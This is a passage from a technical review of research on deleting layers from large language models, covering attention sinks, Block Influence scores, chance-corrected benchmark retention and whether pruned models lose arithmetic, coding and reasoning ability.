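Other groups have gone back to post-norm. *Mix-LN* (2024) used it in the early layers and pre-norm in the deep ones, but training became unstable above 7 billion parameters. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, Mix-LN failed at only 350 million parameters. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports that a modified post-norm trained stably with more than 1,000 layers and beat pre-norm at every depth from 64 to 1,024.

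*LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a competing method, found that LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, even at its own best learning rate. With a shared learning rate, ordinary pre-norm improved up to 256 layers and got worse at 512. This is evidence against the view that deep pre-norm layers contribute nothing, since adding layers helped far beyond the depth of the models engineers usually prune.

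Changing the training can therefore make late layers contribute more. Researchers also removed such layers in two cases, the 130-million-parameter model with LayerNorm Scaling and the models grown from shallow ones, and in both cases removal hurt performance more. Neither case shows what would happen in a model with tens of billions of parameters.

### Attention heads with nothing to do

Sok and colleagues attribute the redundancy of deep layers to how attention heads behave. A head assigns a weight to every token it can attend to, and the softmax function makes these weights add up to 1. Even if no token is relevant, the head must still assign the full weight. Many heads put it on the first token, usually a marker called BOS (beginning of sequence) that carries no meaning. Researchers call this an attention sink.

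The first token can't attend to later tokens, so its hidden state is the same in every text that starts with BOS. A head that puts nearly all its attention weight on this token adds nearly the same vector every time, whatever the text.

Sok and colleagues gave each attention head a sink score, the average attention weight it places on the BOS token, then removed the heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing a head with a high sink score hardly changed the MMLU result, while removing one with a low score sometimes lowered it. The high scores were concentrated in the deeper layers. They hypothesize that the model has largely finished interpreting the text by those layers, so many heads there have no function.

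The evidence is correlational, and Sok and colleagues report no formal derivation of why sinks gather in deep layers. Early layers also fit the pattern less well. In Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, early heads had low sink scores, but removing them still did little harm. In Llama-3.1-8B, some early layers had raised sink scores, but removing their heads occasionally hurt performance. Removing one head of the 272 to 1,152 in these models is also a small change, and MMLU is a coarse test.

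A sink head lowers a layer's BI only if the constant vector it adds is short compared with the stream. That vector can be long, and BI would then include its full effect on the stream.

### Do the two explanations conflict?

For an update perpendicular to the stream, BI depends only on the ratio of their lengths, $r = \|f\|/\|x\|$:

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}} \approx \frac{r^2}{2}$$

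Norm growth makes the denominator of $r$ large, and idle heads may make the numerator small. Both can happen in the same layer, and BI can't be used to distinguish them. Sok and colleagues themselves cite the shrinking relative size of pre-norm updates to justify deleting whole layers. The near-identity derivatives in Llama-2-7B don't distinguish the two explanations either, because a head that adds a constant vector contributes nothing to the derivative.

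Norm growth and attention sinks would affect what a deep layer writes differently. If norm growth were the only cause, deep updates would be about as long as early ones and would still vary with the text. If sinks were the main cause, the attention updates would be short and nearly constant, while the MLP updates need not be. Sinks better fit the findings that He and colleagues could delete attention sublayers with much less loss of performance than MLPs, and that the last layer of Llama-2-7B needs its MLP but hardly its attention. Norm growth doesn't explain either finding because it applies equally to both kinds of sublayer.

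However, attention sinks can't explain redundancy in models without attention heads. Men and colleagues found that Mamba, a language model that has no attention heads but does use pre-norm, also tolerated the deletion of low-BI layers, although several of its benchmark scores were at chance level before pruning.

A more direct test would use a transformer whose softmax has an extra constant in the denominator. A head in such a model can bring all its attention weights close to zero, so it doesn't need to use the first token as a sink. If the deep layers still scored low, sinks could not be the cause. Sok and colleagues mention this design but leave open whether the redundancy would disappear along with the sinks.

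## Which test results survive when low-scoring layers are removed?

The case for deleting low-scoring deep layers rests on benchmark results. Men and colleagues tested ShortGPT on 13 English and Chinese benchmarks after removing about a quarter of each model's parameters, with no further training. Llama-2-13B lost ten of its 40 layers, and its MMLU score fell from 55.00% to 54.69%. The paper's introduction gives 52.2% for the same cut, so the loss was either 0.3 or 2.8 points. Llama-2-7B lost nine of its 32 layers, and its score fell from 45.39% to 43.96%.

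### ShortGPT against other pruning methods

Men and colleagues compared ShortGPT with three other methods. LLM-Pruner uses gradients to choose which groups of weights to remove within layers. SliceGPT replaces each weight matrix with a smaller one, which gives the hidden state fewer entries. LaCo merges similar layers, working from the deepest to the shallowest. The table gives average retention over the 13 benchmarks.

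| Model | LLM-Pruner | SliceGPT | LaCo | ShortGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 73% | 69% | 80% | 86% |
| Llama-2-13B | 71% | 63% | 86% | 92% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 72% | 45% | 74% | 85% |
| Baichuan2-13B | 63% | 40% | 86% | 87% |

Men and colleagues took the numbers for the other three methods from the LaCo paper and reused its models, benchmarks and pruning ratios. LLM-Pruner normally includes a round of training after pruning, but they left it out to make the comparison fair.

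ShortGPT had the highest average score for every model, but not the highest score on every test. On Llama-2-7B, LLM-Pruner and LaCo scored higher than ShortGPT on HellaSwag (56.46% and 55.69%, against 53.02%) and on PIQA, a two-option test about everyday physical tasks. ShortGPT's lead came largely from exam-style tests: MMLU, its Chinese counterpart CMMLU, and RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from English exams in China. LLM-Pruner scored at or below chance on nearly all of these.

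The size of ShortGPT's lead therefore depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Men and colleagues repeated the comparison with LLM-Pruner on the seven tests from the LLM-Pruner paper, which include none of these three. ShortGPT still scored higher, but only by 58.12% to 56.82% on the original Llama-7B and by 61.98% to 61.79% on Llama-13B.

### Correcting for chance

Guessing inflates retention most clearly on two of the 13 tests, CMNLI and WSC. In CMNLI, the model must decide whether one Chinese sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing scores about 33%. WSC is a two-way test of what a pronoun refers to, so guessing scores 50%. The intact Llama-2-7B scored 32.99% on CMNLI and 50.00% on WSC, so it had no above-chance accuracy for pruning to remove.

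For the other tests, one can subtract the chance score $c$ from both results before dividing:

$$\text{corrected retention} = \frac{s_{\text{pruned}} - c}{s_{\text{intact}} - c}$$

The table applies this to ShortGPT's results on Llama-2-7B.

| Test | Chance | Intact | Pruned | Retention | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 45.39% | 43.96% | 97% | 93% |
| CMMLU | 25% | 32.92% | 32.25% | 98% | 92% |
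| RACE-High | 25% | 35.71% | 32.25% | 90% | 68% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 71.26% | 53.02% | 74% | 61% |
| PIQA | 50% | 77.91% | 66.43% | 85% | 59% |
| CMNLI | 33% | 32.99% | 32.95% | 100% | undefined |
| WSC | 50% | 50.00% | 52.46% | 105% | undefined |

Performance on MMLU survives layer removal well, but performance on HellaSwag and PIQA does not. The model retains 85% of its PIQA score but loses about two fifths of its performance above chance. Leaving CMNLI and WSC out of the 13-test average lowers overall retention only from 86% to 84%. Points obtainable by guessing on the other tests have a larger effect on overall retention.

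Even 50% can be too low a baseline for a two-option test. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about passages, and about 62% of the right answers are "yes". After pruning, Llama-2-13B's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 82.39% to 62.48%. The model kept 76% of its original score, but a program that always answered "yes" would do about as well. The score alone doesn't prove that the pruned model always answered "yes".

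The correction also matters for Mamba, which scored at chance on several tests before pruning. With a quarter of its layers removed, it kept 90% of its average score, but on HellaSwag, where the intact model scored well above chance, corrected retention was 74%.

An independent rerun of ShortGPT on Llama-2-7B found average retention close to the original figure, but some of the individual scores differed a lot. *SimDiff* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar pruning ratio and ten of the 13 tests, and measured 88% average retention. In the original, BoolQ rose from 71.62% to 74.71% after pruning, while in the rerun it fell from 70.67% to 65.26%. The pruned model's HellaSwag score was 53.02% in the original and 58.19% in the rerun, where its corrected retention was 72%. On XSum, the summarisation test, the pruned model scored 0.67 in the original and 10.06 in the rerun. The rerun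 used Wikipedia text for calibration instead of books, so it may not have removed exactly the same layers.

### Accuracy and loss come apart

As Gromov and colleagues removed more layers from each model, MMLU accuracy stayed roughly flat over a wide range and then dropped sharply to chance. The drop came when they had removed about 45% to 55% of the layers from the Llama-2 models, 35% from Mistral-7B, 25% from Phi-2 and 20% from the Qwen models. Healing preserved slightly more accuracy and let them remove slightly more layers before the drop. For Llama-2-13B, changing the number or order of the worked examples in the prompt made little difference.

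BoolQ followed the same pattern, except that healing mattered more. The larger Llama-2 models tolerated more pruning. Gromov and colleagues suggest that smaller models may have been trained for longer relative to their size, which leaves fewer parameters to spare, or that deeper models may have more layers to remove.

They also measured cross-entropy loss on held-out web text. To compare models with different vocabularies, they divided each loss by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so a value of 1 means every token is given equal probability. Without healing, the loss jumped towards 1 at about the same cuts where MMLU fell to chance. With healing, it rose slowly and roughly linearly. For Llama-2-70B, this continued until at least 80% of layers were removed, well past the point where its MMLU score had collapsed. A healed model can therefore predict ordinary text fairly well and still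 score at chance on MMLU.

The opposite can happen without healing. Men and colleagues also applied ShortGPT to a quantized version of Llama-2-7B, which stores its weights at lower precision, and recorded both measures as they removed layers.

| Layers left | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.03 | 43.17% |
| 29 | 9.44 | 42.31% |
| 27 | 11.42 | 43.17% |
| 24 | 22.29 | 41.68% |
| 23 | 40.78 | 43.35% |

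Removing nine of the 32 layers made perplexity five times as high as in the intact model, and the typical probability of the right token fell from about 12.5% to 2.5%. MMLU alone would not have revealed this damage, because the score rose by 0.18 points. That is about 25 questions out of roughly 14,000, which is too small a difference to be meaningful.

### How multiple-choice scoring hides the damage

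MMLU scoring doesn't count any probability that moves to tokens other than the four answer letters. Suppose a damaged model gives the right letter a probability of 6% and the other letters 4%, 3% and 2%. The answer counts as correct, but the remaining 85% is on tokens that aren't answers, so the model would probably write something useless if asked to respond.

In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this on individual questions. They selected passage-based questions that the intact Qwen3-8B could answer both in its own words and by choosing from four options. They then pruned the model with WANDA, which here set half of the weights to zero and deleted no layers. After pruning, the model could answer 28% of these questions only when given the options. In those cases, the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth among the 151,936 tokens in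 the vocabulary. A model that always picks its top token would not write a token ranked that low, but the rank is high enough to beat three wrong options.

The options helped only when the right answer was among them. In a separate comparison, Wen and colleagues measured 46.9% accuracy with no options, 75.8% with all four, and 42.2% with only the three wrong ones. So the gain didn't come just from seeing the expected format. Making the wrong options more similar hardly changed the result.

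These figures may not apply directly to layer pruning, because WANDA damages a model differently and most of the effect was in languages other than English. The share of questions that survived only as multiple choice was 12% in English but 50% in Bengali. The smaller Qwen3 models also lost multiple-choice accuracy at least as fast as written accuracy, so the answer options didn't hide the damage in those models.

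More direct evidence comes from *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), which scored layer-pruned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on MMLU in several ways. When the models had to generate their answers, removing middle and deep layers substantially reduced accuracy. Scoring the given options by their probability greatly understated this damage. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that removing even one layer can sharply lower scores on mathematics and programming tests, where the model always has to generate its answers.

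HellaSwag doesn't fit the simple version of this explanation. It is a multiple-choice test, but Gromov and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B's score on it fell with any amount of pruning, while its MMLU score stayed flat. They class HellaSwag as a reasoning test, so the result fits their view of what deep layers do.

The scoring method may also affect which results survive. Evaluation software usually scores HellaSwag by the probability of each whole ending, which depends on the model's predictions for many tokens of ordinary text, so the score is closer to perplexity than a choice between four letters is. PIQA is usually scored in a similar way, and its score also fell under ShortGPT. However, *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers* also scored MMLU by the probability of a continuation and reports that this too understated the damage, so the scoring method is unlikely to be the whole reason.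 Scoring HellaSwag by letter in the same pruned models would help separate the two explanations.

### Removing attention sublayers alone

The results for Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B showed that deleting attention sublayers reduces accuracy far less than deleting whole layers. He et al. report that a larger model, Llama-3-70B, also performed comparably after losing half of its attention sublayers, and TechTalks' *LLMs don’t need all the attention layers, study shows* (2024) describes a similar result for Llama-2-70B.

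*Attention Is All You Need but You Don’t Need All of It*, from a separate group, reports a similar result. Removing a third of the attention sublayers from Llama-2-13B lowered its average on the OpenLLM benchmark by 0.9%. The sublayers that could be removed with little loss in performance were the deeper ones.

Much of the attention in deep layers seems dispensable for these tests, but the MLPs next to it are not, so the results support a narrower claim than "deep layers are redundant". The heavy damage to Gemma-3-4B shows that removing attention also has a limit. The averages come largely from multiple-choice tests, so they could hide damage in the same way as the results for whole layers.

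### Do newer models tolerate as much?

Most of the results so far come from models released in 2023. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, ran ShortGPT without healing on five models from 2024 and 2025. Four of their tests also appear in Men and colleagues' results for Llama-2: HellaSwag, WinoGrande (a two-option pronoun test), and the easy and challenging sets of ARC (school science questions). Guessing would average 31.25% on these four tests. The table gives corrected retention for the four-test average after cuts of two sizes.

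| Model | Smaller cut | Corrected retention | Larger cut | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 21.9% | 76% | 31.6% | 70% |
| Llama-2-13B | 25.0% | 84% | 30.0% | 76% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 21.9% | 74% | 28.1% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.9% | 67% | 28.1% | 17% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.5% | 52% | 32.5% | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.4% | 49% | 25.0% | 34% |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.5% | 44% | 32.5% | 28% |

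On these tests, the newer models tolerate less pruning by BI than the Llama-2 models did, with OLMo-3-7B coming closest to matching them. Llama-3.1-8B does reasonably well without seven layers but loses nearly all of its performance without nine, the same number ShortGPT removed from Llama-2-7B in its main experiment. The comparison is rough because two groups ran the tests. The Llama-2 figures also come from a table with apparent copying errors, where four of SliceGPT's five scores are identical for two different models. The ShortGPT rows used here don't have this problem.

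*SimDiff* found a similar difference within a single study. When layers were removed using ShortGPT, the perplexity of Llama-2-7B rose fairly steadily, while that of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 rose sharply after a certain number of deletions. On eight multiple-choice tests, Llama-3.1-8B kept 84% of its original average score with six layers removed and 59% with eight removed. Guessing would give about 54% of the original average, so the model with eight layers removed scored only slightly above chance.

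The collapse seems to depend on which layers are removed, not just on how many. Yun and colleagues also tried the rule that removes the contiguous run of layers whose input and output are most similar. With nine layers removed from Llama-3.1-8B, this rule averaged 52.0% across their nine tests, compared with 41.3% for ShortGPT. With seven removed, it averaged 42.6%, lower than with nine, while ShortGPT averaged 57.1%.

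Even the best of the four methods for choosing layers that Yun and colleagues compared had a corrected retention of 51% on their nine tests after nine layers were deleted from Qwen3-8B. Retention also varies between studies. When seven layers chosen by BI are deleted from the same model, *Prune & Comp* reports an uncorrected retention of about 85% on its own set of tests, while the results of Yun and colleagues work out at 76%.

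It isn't clear that the models' age is the cause. Gromov and colleagues found that the first generation of Qwen models already tolerated the least pruning, so Qwen3's weakness may be common to Qwen models. Yun and colleagues found that hidden states in Qwen3 stay similar across many layers, while in the other models similarity falls faster with distance between layers, but they don't know why. Longer training could also leave fewer spare parameters, as Gromov and colleagues suggested for small models, but testing that would require training the same model for different lengths of time. Yun and colleagues didn't test on MMLU or heal their models, so their results don't show whether these newer models' MMLU scores would have the same long flat stretch as Llama-2's.

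## What is lost: facts, arithmetic, code or multi-step reasoning?

The 2024 papers already contained signs that models lose some abilities when low-scoring layers are removed. The clearest is on XSum, where the model writes a one-sentence summary. When Men and colleagues removed nine layers from Llama-2-7B, its XSum score fell from 19.40 to 0.67, while its MMLU score hardly changed. The table gives XSum scores after three pruning methods each removed about a quarter of the parameters.

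| Model | Intact | ShortGPT | LaCo | LLM-Pruner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19.40 | 0.67 | 15.64 | 11.51 |
| Llama-2-13B | 23.45 | 17.59 | 14.45 | 19.17 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 20.82 | 0.04 | 12.03 | 15.98 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 25.02 | 15.14 | 12.32 | 13.67 |

ShortGPT destroyed the ability to summarise in both 7B models but not in the 13B ones. The loss of parameters alone can't explain this, because the 7B models kept more than half of their XSum scores when LaCo and LLM-Pruner removed about as many parameters. The difficulty of writing a summary compared with answering a multiple-choice question isn't a sufficient explanation either, because on Llama-2-7B, LLM-Pruner reduced MMLU to chance but preserved 59% of the XSum score, while ShortGPT preserved MMLU but not XSum.

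Accumulated errors may be part of the explanation, but Mamba also generates text token by token, and its XSum score fell only from 15.03 to 14.00 when Men and colleagues removed a quarter of its layers. The 0.67 score may also be unusually low, since the *SimDiff* rerun gave a much higher one.

In the ShortGPT paper's results table, scores on C3, a Chinese reading test, fell from 43.56 to 39.62 in Llama-2-7B and from 64.55 to 56.33 in Baichuan2-7B. This contradicts the paper's text, which describes C3 as a second generative task on which the 7B models fell nearly to zero. The mild drops are not surprising because C3 is a multiple-choice test, which means XSum is the only clearly generative test among the 13.

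### Knowledge in shallow layers, reasoning in deep ones?

Gromov and colleagues tried to find out which kinds of task suffer. Their healed models got steadily worse at predicting ordinary text as they lost layers, even while MMLU accuracy held, so some abilities were presumably getting worse too. The researchers considered whether deep layers might carry out complicated computations such as reasoning while contributing little to stored knowledge, or might matter whenever the model has to write many tokens before it answers.

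To separate the two, they pruned Llama-2-70B and tested it on GSM8K, on HellaSwag, and on MMLU with chain of thought, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Together with ordinary MMLU, these tests cover all four combinations:

| | Model writes nothing | Model writes a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Classed as knowledge | MMLU: flat at first | MMLU with chain of thought: flat at first |
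| Classed as reasoning | HellaSwag: falls at once | GSM8K: falls at once |

MMLU with chain of thought held up longer than HellaSwag, the opposite of what we would expect if long outputs were the problem. Gromov and colleagues call this initial evidence for the first hypothesis. They conclude that shallow layers probably play a critical role in storing knowledge, while deeper layers are important for computations such as mathematical reasoning.

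The chain-of-thought result is weaker evidence than it looks. The intact model scored about 43% on MMLU with chain of thought and about 69% without it. The first score is only 18 points above chance, so it had less room to fall. And since the model did better without a chain of thought, its answers may not have depended much on the chain when it wrote one.

Deleting deep layers can only show that those layers are unnecessary for MMLU, so the claim that shallow layers store the knowledge also needs more evidence. Deleting shallow layers would have to hurt knowledge more than reasoning to show that knowledge is stored there in particular. In practice it hurts nearly everything, because all later layers then receive altered input. Gromov and colleagues leave open whether models store knowledge in shallow layers, in middle layers or throughout the stack.

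### The case of HellaSwag

The argument depends heavily on HellaSwag, the only one of the four tests that they class as reasoning and that doesn't require the model to write. Researchers disagree about what HellaSwag measures. Men and colleagues also list it under reasoning. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song and colleagues) treats it as a test of commonsense knowledge. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha and colleagues) groups it with MMLU as a classification benchmark, because both require the model to rank given answers.

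*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) proposes distinguishing knowledge from reasoning by how much the model has to transform information to reach the answer. Recalling a fact takes little or no transformation, and reasoning takes more. Most tasks need both, so the paper places tasks on a continuum. By this definition, HellaSwag might well be near the knowledge end, since choosing the most likely ending to an everyday scene seems to depend more on knowing how such scenes usually go than on reasoning.

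*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Llama-3-8B with two ways of choosing layers. With cosine similarity, the results were much like those of Gromov and colleagues. MMLU was stable at first, while HellaSwag and especially GSM8K dropped. The second method chose the layers whose removal least reduced accuracy on the task's own training questions, measuring again after each deletion. It kept HellaSwag accuracy above 75% with 22% of the layers removed, compared with 78.94% for the intact model.

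So the model can do HellaSwag without about a fifth of its layers if the right ones are removed. The immediate drop that Gromov and colleagues saw may reflect their choice of layers more than a need for every layer.

Choosing by accuracy helps less when slightly more of the model is removed. Hinostroza and colleagues also compared the two criteria after removing 25% of the model, again calibrating on each task's training questions. The percentages in brackets are retention corrected for guessing.

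| Test | Intact | Chosen by cosine similarity | Chosen by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 78.94% | 69.52% (83%) | 71.53% (86%) |
| MMLU | 65.11% | 44.05% (47%) | 62.97% (95%) |

The criterion for choosing layers had little effect on HellaSwag scores but a large effect on MMLU scores. When layers were chosen by similarity, MMLU, the supposed knowledge test, lost more than HellaSwag, the supposed reasoning test, the reverse of what Gromov and colleagues saw in Llama-2-70B. These results come from a different model, and the earlier flat stretch in MMLU scores did appear when fewer layers were removed. But they make it hard to use the contrast between the two tests as evidence about where knowledge and reasoning are located.

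Song and colleagues deleted layers of Llama-3.1-8B one at a time. Removing an early layer cut HellaSwag accuracy by up to 30 points, while removing a middle or late layer made a negligible difference and sometimes helped slightly. If HellaSwag measures reasoning, no single middle or late layer is necessary for that kind of reasoning.

Accuracy on GSM8K is much more sensitive to layer removal. Hinostroza and colleagues found minimal loss only up to two deleted layers, even when they used accuracy to choose the layers. Shrestha and colleagues removed seven layers from Qwen-2.5-7B, a quarter of the total, each time choosing the layer whose removal did the least harm on GSM8K's training problems. Accuracy on the test problems still fell from 89.4% to 2.1% before any retraining. A step-by-step search can miss a better combination of layers, but a poor similarity score can't explain this drop because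 the search didn't use one.

### Deleting one layer at a time

Unlike HellaSwag, GSM8K requires multi-step reasoning, exact arithmetic and a fairly long written answer. Song and colleagues tested MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematical problems that requires less writing. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing an early layer lowered accuracy by up to 6 points, and removing some middle layers also lowered it. Middle layers therefore seem to contribute to mathematics even when the model only chooses between options, but the losses are far smaller than on GSM8K.

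To look more closely at generative tests, Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time from the instruction-following versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and ran each altered model on GSM8K, HumanEval+ and XSum. They generally skipped the first layer because removing it gave poor results.

A few layers were expendable, including early layers in Qwen and some deeper ones in Llama. The Qwen result goes against the usual rule that early layers matter most, but it fits the islands of high similarity that Gromov and colleagues saw among the shallow layers of older Qwen models. Removing certain other layers caused sharp drops on GSM8K and HumanEval+. The depth of these layers differed between models and between the two tests, so a list of critical layers from one model can't be applied to another.

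XSum scores stayed mostly stable, except at layers whose removal damaged the model's text in general. This is evidence against the view that any task requiring written text will reveal the damage. But the comparison with GSM8K isn't quite fair, because an XSum answer is one sentence and summary scores usually measure word overlap. A slightly wrong summary still earns most of its points, while one wrong digit can make a whole GSM8K solution wrong.

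XSum performance also does not stay stable under larger cuts. When Shrestha and colleagues removed 25% of the layers and fine-tuned the models, Mistral's XSum retention never exceeded 11%. Llama's ranged from 3% to 86%, depending on the layers removed and the training data. They warn that the effect of removing several layers may not equal the sum of the single-layer effects, and they use single deletions only to identify ways pruned models might fail.

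### Wrong sums and mismatched brackets

One such failure is in basic arithmetic. In an example from GSM8K, the pruned model had to calculate how many eggs a man collects in a week if he starts with 4 chickens, ends up with eight times as many, and collects six eggs a day from each. It correctly found that he has 32 chickens and set up the right multiplications, but it gave 32 × 6 as 364 (it is 192) and then 364 × 7 as 2,448 (it is 2,548).

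To study arithmetic separately from writing, Shrestha and colleagues used 200 problems with single-digit numbers, such as (7 + 5) − 6. They looked only at the first token after "Answer:" and restricted the choice to the digits 0 to 9, so guessing would score about 10%. For each deletion they recorded two things:

- whether the correct digit had the highest probability;
- how far its log-probability had moved from its value in the intact model.

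Removing a layer near the middle of Llama substantially lowered both measures. The layers whose removal lowered them matched those whose removal had hurt GSM8K, which suggests that many of the GSM8K errors come from failed arithmetic, though we can't tell how many from this match.

Even the intact Llama gets only about 60% of the test right, presumably because it cannot write down intermediate results. With a quarter of the layers removed, the average score across the three model families is 29%.

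Since the arithmetic answer is a single token, errors can't accumulate across tokens. MMLU scoring also uses only one token when the model picks a letter, and Song and colleagues found that deleting one layer from Llama-3.1-8B lowers MMLU scores mainly when that layer is among the earliest. Shrestha and colleagues used an instruction-tuned version of the same model and found the damage to arithmetic near the middle layers. Answer length can't explain this difference. A better explanation is that some middle layers perform computations that arithmetic requires and most MMLU questions don't.

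Pruning causes a comparable loss in programming. HumanEval+ tests programs by running them, so Shrestha and colleagues could sort the failures into unbalanced parentheses, undefined variables and other invalid syntax. Removing layer 23 of Qwen sharply increased the number of parenthesis errors. In one example, a pruned model had to count how many elements of a list must change for it to read the same in both directions. Its method was correct, but it wrote `arr[n - 1 - i)`, closing a square bracket with a round one, so the program was invalid and scored zero.

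Removing certain layers of Mistral made it write malformed markers around its code, which can disrupt the evaluation software even if the program is correct. A drop in a coding score can therefore reflect bad formatting as well as bad logic or syntax.

### Why repetition is not the whole explanation

Pruned models often repeat themselves, and a model that keeps repeating the same sentence won't solve a maths problem. Shrestha and colleagues measured repetition by counting repeated four-token sequences and by computing Self-BLEU, which measures how similar parts of the generated text are to each other. Removing early or late layers often raised both measures. When they removed layer 2 of Qwen, repetition rose and scores dropped sharply.

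At other layers, repetition and score drops did not occur together. Near the sharp drops on mathematics and code in Qwen and Llama, the text remained largely normal, so these models failed without getting stuck in repetition. Removing layer 24 of Mistral caused a spike in repetition but no corresponding drop in scores, as the model gave a valid answer first and then rambled. The arithmetic test also suggests that repetition doesn't explain all the failures, because a model can't repeat itself within a single token.

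Repetition therefore explains some failures, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a wrong answer. A repair method that only stops the repetition could leave the model's arithmetic as bad as before.

### Are the layers needed for reasoning deep?

If Gromov and colleagues are right, the layers whose removal lowers GSM8K accuracy should lie deep in the stack. Song and colleagues tested this by deleting single layers, with mixed results. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 lowered accuracy by more than 50 points in the worst cases, with either one or four worked examples in the prompt. Layer 6 is in the first fifth of the stack. Layer 35 is the last layer, since the numbering starts at 0, and the last layer tends to be indispensable in other models and on other measures too. Only layer 23 is the kind of deep, non-final layer that the hypothesis concerns.

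Within layer 35, most of the damage came from removing a few attention heads. Removing just one of them lowered the score by about 60 points, while removing most of the others had little or no effect. This is surprising because the last attention sublayer of Llama-2-7B hardly mattered for perplexity. The difference could be due to the model or to the test.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B fit the hypothesis even less well. With chain-of-thought prompts, GSM8K accuracy depended most on shallow and middle layers, and the most damaging deletions lowered it by 60 points or more. The same was true of a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, that is, trained to imitate that reasoning model's outputs. In the distilled version, removing single heads in layers 12, 18 and 30 never lowered accuracy by more than about 3 points, so the dependence on a few heads seen in Qwen3-8B isn't universal.

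Song and colleagues also moved weights between the distilled and original Llama models, replacing the matrix that writes one layer's attention output into the residual stream. Putting the original matrix into an early or middle layer of the distilled model lowered its GSM8K score by up to 6 points, while replacing it in later layers had comparatively little effect. They state in their abstract that reasoning relies heavily on deeper layers, but their Llama experiments suggest that much of the ability depends on shallow and middle layers.

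*Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reaches a conclusion closer to that of Gromov and colleagues without removing any layers. It compares each layer's hidden states when the model answers directly (fast thinking) and when it reasons first (slow thinking). In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, these states were similar in the lower layers and diverged in the higher ones. The paper interprets this as lower layers retrieving knowledge and higher layers adjusting for reasoning.

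Other explanations fit the same data. Early differences can grow through later layers, and the last layers prepare the next token, which will often differ between a direct answer and a chain of thought. A layer whose hidden states differ between the two modes therefore isn't necessarily where the reasoning happens. Deleting layers tests more directly which ones a task needs, and in these experiments the critical layers lie at different depths in different models.

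### Recognising a fact and producing it

There is little direct evidence about how well models recall facts after layer deletion. The benchmarks that Men, Gromov, Song, Shrestha and their colleagues used to test pruned models include no closed-book or cloze test in which the model has to write the fact. MMLU is a poor measure of recall because a model can pick the right option without being able to write the answer unaided. A closed-book test measures recall directly by having the model answer from memory, as it can with TriviaQA and Natural Questions when it is given no supporting text. A cloze prompt does something similar by stopping just before the fact, as in "The capital of Australia is".

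The nearest substitute is MMLU with written answers. Song and colleagues found losses with it that are hard to reconcile with the flat chain-of-thought curve Gromov and colleagues found for Llama-2-70B. That model is about nine times the size of Song and colleagues' models and may have more capacity to spare, and the prompts also differed. Running both versions on the same pruned models would show which of these differences matters. Even then, many MMLU questions require calculation or inference, so a drop wouldn't necessarily mean the model had lost facts.

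Song and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on science questions from the OpenBookQA dataset, with and without relevant evidence. They scored both versions using the probabilities the model assigned to the given options. Supplying evidence raised accuracy and reduced the harm from deleting a layer, with the largest benefits in the middle and deeper layers. This hints that those layers help recall facts, but the evidence may also make the questions easier in other ways.

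Their key-value test measures lookup in the prompt, not recall of stored facts. In this type of test, the prompt contains key-value pairs, and the model has to find the value that belongs to a given key. Removing one of the first few layers of Llama-3.1-8B cut accuracy by up to 80 points, while removing any later layer left it nearly perfect. The older Llama-1-7B also lost accuracy when Song and colleagues removed certain middle layers, including layers 8 and 10, so even simple lookup doesn't depend on the same depths in every model.

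Pruning lowers scores on some knowledge tests even when the model only has to recognise the answer. Men and colleagues class CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge, under knowledge. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on it fell from 64.62% to 47.99% after ShortGPT removed nine layers. The corrected retention was 63%, close to the 61% for HellaSwag and far below the 93% for MMLU. In Baichuan2-7B, accuracy fell from 85.56% to 65.63% on CHID, where the model fills a gap in a text with the right Chinese idiom. MMLU accuracy is thus unusually stable for a knowledge test, and it doesn't show that pruned models keep their knowledge in general.

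### Long chains of thought

Reasoning models write hundreds or thousands of tokens before they give an answer. Their accuracy usually rises with the amount of computation used on a question, which researchers call test-time scaling. The model can use more computation by writing a longer chain of thought (sequential scaling) or by making several separate attempts (parallel scaling).

Pruning damage that is too slight to notice in short answers could ruin long chains of reasoning, because each additional token is another chance for a fatal mistake. If each token independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of introducing a fatal mistake, about 99% of 100-token answers would avoid one, but only 44% of 8,192-token answers would.

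In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested this on two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B (a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model). They removed one to three layers with ShortGPT, by deleting deep layers first, or by merging neighbouring layers with LaCo. They varied the thinking limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens and averaged results over three runs. The tests were MATH500 (500 competition problems), GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and AIME24 (30 problems from an American mathematics competition).

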